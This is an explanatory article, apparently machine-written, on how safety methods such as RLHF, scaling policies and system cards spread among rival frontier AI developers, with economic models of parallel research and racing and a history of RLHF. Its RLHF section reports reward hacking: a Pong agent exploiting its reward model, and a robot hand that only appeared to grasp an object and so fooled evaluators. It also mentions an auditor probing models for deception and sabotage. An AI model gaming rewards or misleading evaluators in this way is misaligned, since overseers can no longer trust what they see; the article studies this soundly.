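# Safety innovation and its spread among rival frontier AI developers

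## What counts as a safety innovation, and how can its spread be measured?

A safety innovation is a new technique, tool, policy or disclosure practice meant to make AI models less likely to cause harm. Examples include training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers and letting outsiders test a model before its release. A small group of competing companies developed many of these methods or made them routine, and each company has had to decide what to do about its rivals' methods. An international review of AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The spread of a good method therefore depends largely on rivals' choices, and people who follow the industry disagree about whether competition makes those choices better or worse.

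### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. No official list exists, but the research group Epoch AI tracks five of the top ones, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of Facebook's owner; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI narrowed the gap considerably during the year, but a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) would not say that they had caught up, and a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

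Any account of how safety methods spread should also include Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, which build strong models even if they trail the leaders. All four are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which a panel of seven experts grades companies on their safety practices. Some of these four companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

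| Developer | Epoch AI estimate of computing capacity, end of 2025 (equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips) | Future of Life Institute overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | C |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | C+ |
| Meta | 1.00 million | D+ |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | F |
| Z.ai | no estimate | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no estimate | D- |
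| DeepSeek | no estimate | F |
| Mistral | no estimate | F |

Anthropic, one of the three leaders, was founded in 2021 by seven former employees of another, OpenAI. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start what became Anthropic, a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and some added that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get on. This shared past makes it harder to trace how ideas spread, because employees may have brought a method from one company to the other years before either published a paper about it.

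### How developers train a model, and where safety work enters

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make that error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do so in post-training, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. If the score comes from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement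 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and does the scoring. Developers alternate training with tests until the model meets their specifications, then build it into a product with other components, such as filters that block harmful requests.

Safety innovations enter at different points in this process. Some are training techniques that change the model itself, such as RLHF and constitutional training, in which an AI applies a written list of principles, replacing much of the human labelling. Others are research tools that help people examine a model. Interpretability tools explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, while automated auditors study it from the outside. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) describes one such auditor, Petri, an AI agent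 that draws a target model into realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception, sabotage or flattery, while a separate model scores the results.

The other two kinds concern how the company behaves. Company policies bind (or claim to bind) the developer's own decisions. The main example is the scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, which requires the developer to strengthen a model's safeguards or hold the model back once it reaches a stated threshold of dangerous capability. Disclosure and testing practices let outsiders see what the company has done. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Embedded evaluators go further, since they are outside assessors with continuing, staff-like access inside the company.

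Sorting safety innovations by kind is useful because outsiders can track some kinds much more easily than others. A company that adopts system cards has to publish one, so the publication date is on record. But a training technique runs on private computers, and the public usually learns of it only if the company discloses it.

A safety innovation can also serve other purposes. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime and more pleasant to use, so a company might adopt it only to please customers. RLHF would still be a safety innovation, but its spread would be weaker evidence of how much the adopting companies cared about safety.

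### The dispute over rivalry

One side holds that competition makes every developer cut corners. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) that all the labs "succumb to the incentives." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which a company that holds back alone falls behind while doing little to lower the overall risk, so it loosens its commitments. That speeds up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen further.

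Some public evidence supports this side. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, and some had made the pledge conditional on what competitors do.

The other side holds that competition uncovers safety methods and spreads them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete." On this view, a developer that shows customers and regulators a safer product puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Customers have rewarded a safety limit in at least one case. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, Axios reported, its app rose within days to the top of Apple's download charts.

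Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools (tools for getting a model to behave as its developer intends). He cites Petri's results, in which misbehaviour fell sharply over 2025 and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not xAI, made significant progress. These results are evidence that models improved on the test while growing more capable, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a developer without rivals might have wanted the same improvement. Anthropic's head of alignment has also welcomed Petri's score as a number to optimise, and the more a developer optimises a score, the less it reveals about behaviour outside the test. Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will last as capabilities grow.

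Distinguishing the invention of safety measures from their adoption resolves part of the disagreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that competition can produce safety improvements. When customers object to an untrustworthy model, its developer hurries to fix it, and if one company finds a fix, the others come under pressure to find theirs. But he doubts that this pressure will ever reach every relevant developer, which he calls the "adoption problem". The distinction also appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored companies' published plans. On risk governance (roughly, who in the company makes decisions and who checks them), some developers already had mature practices that others had not adopted. On risk analysis, the study suggests, mature practices may not yet exist for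 anyone to adopt.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans towards seeing adoption as the larger problem. It argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives to use them. Even if that is right, rivalry could still be a good source of new methods, for economic reasons discussed in the next section. Testing either claim requires establishing who had a method and when.

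### Five levels of adoption

"Company B has adopted the method" can mean very different things. It helps to separate five levels, each with its own sort of evidence.

1. A rival studies the method in a paper. The evidence is the paper, which often reports work on a small experimental model.
2. A rival uses the method in training. The evidence is a technical report or a statement from the company about how it trains its models.
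3. A rival uses the method in a released model. The evidence is a system card or similar document about a product that people can use.
4. A rival promises the method in public. The evidence is a policy, a pledge or a signed agreement.
5. The law requires the method. The evidence is a statute or regulation with a date from which it applies.

Not every method passes through the levels in order. A scaling policy is a promise from the day it appears and has no training stage. For a research tool, the closest equivalent to use in a released model is a developer relying on it in safety checks before release. A law can also come before some companies have done anything, so those companies start at level five.

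By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, over half of them during that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That count shows that such promises are widespread, but not how many of the companies had changed the way they test or release models.

### Adoption lag

Adoption lag is the time between the first public description of a method and the first dated public evidence that a rival uses it. Suppose that a company named Alder publishes a paper on a new training technique on 1 March 2023. On 1 September 2023, researchers at its rival, Birch, publish a paper that tests the technique on a small model. On 1 March 2024, Birch releases a product and states in the system card that it trained the underlying model with the technique. A third company, Cedar, never mentions the technique.

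Birch reached level one after six months and level three after twelve. Its adoption lag is twelve months, because publishing a paper about a method does not count as using it. Cedar had not adopted the method by 1 December 2026, 45 months after Alder's paper, so its lag is at least 45 months. Leaving Cedar out would be a mistake, because the average would then be twelve months and make the industry look quick. Including Cedar at its minimum raises the average to at least 28.5 months.

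Now add what outsiders cannot see. Alder had been using the technique privately since September 2022, six months before its paper. Birch began using it in July 2023, eight months before its system card. The private lag, from Alder's first use to Birch's, was ten months. The public figure differs because each company waited before disclosing:

public lag = private lag + rival's disclosure delay − originator's disclosure delay

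Here that gives 12 = 10 + 8 − 6. The public lag is accurate when both companies wait equally long to disclose, and it makes the spread look slower than it was when the rival waits longer.

The calculation is easier for policies, because a developer adopts a policy by publishing it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of Meta, which published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the first version of its own. Adler concludes that if this is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one."

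### What the measure misses

Secrecy is the most obvious problem, and the arithmetic above shows which way it skews the measurement. A similar problem arises when other people finish a company's models. Responding to its poor grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that businesses using its open-weight models can build in whatever safety controls they need. Those controls would not appear in Mistral's own documents. Developers still need safety practices of their own, but if a developer doesn't mention a safeguard, that is weak evidence that nobody is applying it to the developer's models.

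Counting adopters by name causes a different kind of error. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Both tie safeguards to capability thresholds, but a search for either title would miss the other document. One label can also cover unequal contents. A yes-or-no count would treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as equal adopters, but on risk governance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's framework at 49%, OpenAI's at 35%, Microsoft's at 25% and Amazon's at 21%.

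Companies also announce safety measures they do not practise, which makes adoption look faster than it is. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven follow-through, strongest for measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and weakest for protecting model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute found a gap between leaders' messaging and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." Companies can also drop a pledge later, as happened with the pledges to pause, but the lag does not reflect this because it is based only on the date the pledge was made.

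The hardest limit to overcome is that a public lag doesn't show whether one company copied another. If Birch's engineers had worked out the technique themselves and were using it by January 2023, two months before Alder's paper, the public lag would still be twelve months and would look exactly like copying. Historians call it multiple discovery when groups independently make the same finding at about the same time. Outside pressure can also look like copying. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic started a race to the top, because the companies faced the same regulators and may have been responding to them. Better evidence of copying would be a rival's paper that cites the original, wording that reappears in a rival's policy, or a first-hand account. The case for copying is weaker when a company adopts a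 practice just before a law or an international summit calls for it.

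## Why might competing developers find safety methods that one developer would miss?

Nobody knows in advance which safety idea will work, and a company pursues only the ideas that its managers approve. A lone developer could therefore miss a good method because it tried too few approaches or because its managers rejected the right one. If several rivals are looking, there is a better chance that one of them will try it. Economists developed both parts of this argument between 1959 and 1968, in work on markets and fighter aircraft. Others have identified conditions under which the argument fails, and some of them seem to hold for AI safety.

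### Competition as a way of finding things out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. People hold races and examinations because they don't know who will win, and he thought markets were useful for the same reason. People learn through competition which goods are scarce and how much others value them, though economic theory usually treated these facts as given. Someone with an unusual mix of skills can't tell a government office everything they might usefully do, but they can spot an opportunity once they can see from prices what buyers want and how urgently.

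Hayek held that only the managers' knowledge can influence the decisions of an organisation with a single set of goals, whereas a market can draw on what all its participants know. On this view, an AI developer could employ a researcher with the right idea and still miss it. Hayek also thought that competition spreads discoveries, because people who are willing to experiment find better methods and everyone whose income depends on the market has to copy them or lose out.

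Applying this to safety methods stretches the argument. Hayek was mostly talking about particular and temporary facts, such as where demand has just risen, rather than the general facts that science looks for. He chose not to discuss competition's role in technical progress. A reliable way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks more like a general fact. He also conceded that nobody can test his theory in the cases that matter, because if we don't know what there is to find, we can't tell how much of it competition has missed. He thought the best available evidence was that societies with competition discover more than societies without it. We can't make that comparison for frontier AI, because there is only one such industry.

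### Why several attempts can beat one

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, Richard Nelson asked when the Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. He concluded that it should when it wants a large advance, when it is unclear which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

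Nelson illustrated the point in a 1961 paper with a fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) went back over the numbers. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design (a 40% chance) takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one (60%) takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.36, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

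Scherer pointed out that this leaves out a cheaper strategy of building one prototype and starting another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel research is therefore mainly a way to save time, which would make it useful for AI safety if models keep getting more capable while developers try one idea after another.

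Suppose four developers each try one approach to the same safety problem, and each approach has a 20% chance of working. The table shows how much the benefit of having four developers depends on other assumptions.

| Case | Assumptions | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, one approach | The developer spends a full budget | 0.20 |
| Four independent developers | Each spends a full budget, and one approach's failure says nothing about the others | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 |
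| Four developers who often think alike | Each spends a full budget, but half the time all four back the same idea, which works for all of them or for none | 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Four independent developers sharing one budget | Having less money cuts each approach's chance to 0.08 | 1 − 0.92⁴ = 0.28 |
| Four developers sharing one budget who often think alike | Both problems at once | 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.18 |

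The 0.59 figure is for an industry that spends four times as much as the lone developer. A fairer comparison holds total spending fixed, which shrinks the advantage to 0.28 against 0.20. Even that advantage depends on diminishing returns to spending. A developer with a quarter of the budget has a 0.08 chance of success, which is more than a quarter of 0.20. If the chance of success were proportional to spending, each developer would have a chance of 0.05, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeds would be only 0.19, slightly worse than for one developer who puts the whole budget into a single idea (last row).

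Every case also assumes that a success by one developer counts as a success for all. If the other three never learn of the method or decline to use it, most of the world's AI models are no safer.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that rivals tend to choose research projects that are too similar. In their model, two companies choose projects and the better result earns the whole reward. If one company moves to a more unusual project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed when that company fails. Society benefits from that but the company doesn't, so it chooses a less unusual project than would be best for society. Frontier developers are also alike because they hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. I therefore expect that assuming rivals search independently overstates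 the benefit of rivalry.

### Could one developer try everything itself?

A single developer with four teams and four budgets would also have a 0.59 chance, and it could avoid duplicated work. Similarly, the Air Force in the fighter example was a single buyer choosing how many designs to fund.

Single organisations have often tried several approaches to one problem. According to Scherer, DuPont synthesised 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five into further experiments. The Manhattan Project began with five ways of producing material for atomic bombs and carried four into production. Its leaders could not have known at the start which would succeed. In December 1941 they rated centrifuges one of the two best methods, but in November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge plant because the technique had proved intractable.

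Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, asked why a single organisation can't do everything that a group of companies can do. Sah and Stiglitz had earlier argued, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, that the number of companies may not matter at all. In their model, companies compete on price and can each run several projects aimed at the same innovation. A company profits only if every rival fails, and an extra project adds nothing if one of the company's other projects succeeds. An extra project therefore adds profit only if all the others fail, whoever owns them. Suppose each project costs $1 million, has a 20% chance of success and would earn $10 million if it alone succeeded. A fourth project has an expected return of 0.2 × 0.8³ × 10 = $1.02 million, so a company will fund it, but a fifth would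 return only $0.82 million, which is less than it costs. The industry runs four projects whether two companies have two each or four companies have one each.

Farrell and colleagues showed that this result depends on the type of competition. It does not hold if companies compete by choosing how much to produce, or if they form a cartel. Letina's *The road not taken* supports the view that rivals explore more widely. In its model, a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the duplication between them, while more intense competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

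The internal structure of a company matters too. Farrell and colleagues found conditions under which organisations with more layers of management pursue fewer research projects. To see how this might happen, suppose an odd safety idea needs approval from three managers in turn, each of whom approves such ideas 70% of the time. The idea gets through all three 34% of the time. If researchers propose it at four companies with the same rule, at least one company will approve it 81% of the time, assuming the managers all judge independently. This seems to me the best reason to expect rivals to find methods that one company would miss. It holds even if the rivals are no cleverer or richer, as long as their managers make different mistakes. A large developer could get much of the same benefit by letting several teams spend money without asking permission.

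### Who would pay for safety research?

Rivals might find more safety methods than a single developer would, but only if they have a reason to look. Hayek's argument relies on buyers to show producers what is worth finding. Customers can tell when a chatbot insults them or refuses a harmless request, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether it would deceive its own developer in a situation that has not yet arisen. The victims of such failures may not be customers. Competition for customers should therefore be much better at producing methods that fix visible faults than methods that prevent rare disasters.

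Copying can also discourage research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free market will invest too little in research because research is risky and inventors cannot keep most of the value of what they find. For example, if someone finds that a metal resists heat, other inventors will test similar metals, and patent law can't realistically make them pay for the hint. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to copy it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimated that perhaps 25 organisations could have made one this way by the end of 1947.

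The knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst for basic research. Interpretability research seems particularly prone to it because much of the work has no immediate use in a product.

Once a safety method exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but a company that expects rivals to copy its method for free has less reason to invent it. A developer still has some reason to invent if it worries about a disaster caused by a rival's model, because it gains when the rival copies the method. A developer whose staff care about safety for its own sake also has a reason to invent. Kenneth Arrow noted that much basic research depends on motives other than profit, and concluded that governments or other non-profit bodies would need to fund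 research to reach the ideal amount.

Arrow's analysis also contains an argument for rivalry. A company that already dominates its market gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits it already earns. A monopolist that makes $60 million a year would gain only $40 million from a major invention that raised its profits to $100 million. An outside inventor who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might collect the full $100 million. He found that the incentive to invent is smaller than society would want under both monopoly and competition.

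He thought that research should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. This works well only if every project can see the others' results, which fully independent companies have little reason to allow. Several developers that publish their safety research come closer to this ideal than a single developer or several secretive ones.

### How more rivals can make everyone less safe

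*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger that developers may skip precautions they already know about, a danger the discovery argument leaves out. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

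In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

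*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When μ = 1 and enmity (*e*) is 1, increasing the number of teams from two to four lowers the safety level each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. If enmity falls to 0.5, teams take every precaution when there are two of them and run a 50% risk when there are four.

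More teams also make the race more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. When each team knows only its own, more teams can reduce the danger, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win in a larger field. In that case, if *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. But if μ = 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. The dangerous information in their model is about who is ahead, so this finding is not an argument against publishing safety methods.

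The model can't show whether rivals would discover better safety methods, because it assumes that each unit of safety always reduces a team's progress by one unit. "Safety tax" is the field's term for the money, time or capability that a developer gives up by using a safety method. To account for invention, let *k* be the safety tax per unit of safety, so that *s* = μ / (*k* × *e* × *n*). If four teams find a method that halves *k*, and all of them use it, their safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which is what two teams would have chosen without the method. In this version, doubling the number of rivals makes the world safer only if it also leads to discoveries that more than halve the safety tax.

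The model is also crude in that it has a single race with one winner and no reward for being careful. Real developers release one AI model after another and can lose customers or face regulators after an accident. But many people inside the companies recognise the pressure the model describes. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one lab from slowing down alone.

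### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a good example can counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes three ways one careful company could make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals feel pressure to adopt similar practices. Its detailed analyses of risk also help the public oversee the industry.

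Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

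If this is right, it partly solves the problem that buyers can't see how safe a product is. AI researchers can judge a safety practice far better than most customers can, and companies compete hard to hire them. But candidates can respond only to practices they have heard of, so competition for hires rewards public policies and published research more than unpublicised work on internal security.

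Amodei also has an interest in this argument, because his company benefits if recruits, customers and regulators believe that its success makes everyone safer. He tells the recruitment story without naming a practice, a rival or a date, so nobody can check it against the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who covers AI closely, suggested in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical response, that candidates may cite a safety practice to help them get the job, because they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture. Rivals would then misjudge how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thought that the effects were usually good.

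The larger disagreement is about whether the benefits of leading justify speeding up the field. Amodei admits that a race to the top works better for a company at the front, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one towards better safety, and that this isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself says a company in second place can still push its rivals to improve, though less strongly.

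His theory is also mostly about how methods spread. The race to the top would still work as he describes if one developer invented all the safety methods and its rivals copied them. To show that rivalry also produces new methods, one would need cases in which a competitor found something that the leader had missed or rejected.

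## Where did training on human feedback come from, and how did it reach every developer?

OpenAI and DeepMind are now rivals, but in 2017 they developed the modern form of RLHF together. They built on the older idea that a machine can learn from people's approval when nobody knows how to write its goal as code.

### Early attempts to train machines by approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person trained a program by pressing one key to approve of what it had just done and another to disapprove. The program learned to predict its trainer's approval and chose the action it predicted would get the most. Nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris. The programs ignored the game's score, and by the third game they cleared 66 lines on average. The best methods that learned from the score eventually cleared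 hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred.

A TAMER trainer had to watch constantly and react within a fraction of a second. From about 2011, other academics worked on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Some asked people to compare whole attempts, which took a lot of time. Others used short clips but tested them only with simulated judges. Most of the parts of RLHF existed by 2014, but nobody had shown that they would work with large neural networks, which learn from so much experience that a person could never review it all.

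### The 2017 collaboration

In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* showed that deep reinforcement learning systems could learn from people's judgments of their behavior. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as earlier academic work and described their contribution as scaling it up.

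Both organisations worried that a machine given a slightly wrong goal may pursue it in ways nobody wanted, and that most goals that matter are hard to state exactly. They also had a reason to work together. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that safety research had to be open and collaborative so that the best practices would spread as widely as possible. In Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), Amodei justified starting with video games and simulated robots by arguing that people who fear serious failures should study the mundane ones that AI systems already produce.

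Neither organisation sold a chatbot at the time, and OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so they gave up little by cooperating. Christiano also saw learning from human judgement as the basis for later, more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided. Many researchers thought that even the basic version would need too much human time. Christiano considered demonstrating it with simulated judges, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing.

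### How it works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent (the program in training) acts in a game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better one, calls it a tie or passes.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then learns from the improved model.

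The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%. If the person picks clip 2, which the model had given a 27% chance, training changes the model's weights to raise the total for clips like clip 2 and lower it for clips like clip 1. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

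They asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people were much more consistent at comparing. To save human time, they trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Backflips and endless rallies

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a clumsier flip.

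On eight standard robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true score. Leike and colleagues reported that a person needed to review only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour. The online edition of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimated that the human labour for one Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. At that price, reducing the human labour further would save little.

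Results on the seven Atari games were weaker, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. But on Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because one-second clips of that game are hard to judge. Leike and colleagues also listed Breakout as a failure.

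The agent could also learn to satisfy the reward model without doing what people wanted. When the researchers collected all their feedback at the start of training on Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. The reward model was giving high scores to situations on which it had no human feedback. In another experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and evaluators approved. OpenAI's researchers fixed that case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. Continued feedback can correct the Pong problem, but it could not have corrected the robot hand, because the evaluators believed the hand was holding the object.

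### From games to language

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language next. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford tried it on an older type of language model, but the results did not look promising enough to pursue. OpenAI published its first full attempt in September 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, the company's language model at the time, and had people compare passages of text instead of clips.

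A language model can earn high scores from a reward model by writing strange text, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

adjusted reward = *r* − β × log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a piece of text, ρ is the original model's probability of writing it, π is the trained model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a passage scores 3 and training has made it 7.4 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β at 0.5 the adjusted reward is about 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.

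Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a more positive tone, and people preferred the result to the original model's writing 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to copy as a result. Labellers chose the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options.

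Florian Böhm and other academic researchers published similar work at about the same time as OpenAI, training a reward function on human ratings of summaries. This was a small case of multiple discovery. They studied that one task in more detail than OpenAI, which used larger models on several tasks.

A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed the labelling by training their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking the work throughout, which brought labellers' agreement with researchers to 77%. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the models trained on feedback writing longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people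 still preferred the best model's summaries about 65% of the time. OpenAI released nearly 65,000 of the comparisons along with some code, which other developers could build on.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) applied the method to everything customers asked of GPT-3, a much larger model. Most developers later copied the sequence used to train the resulting models, InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

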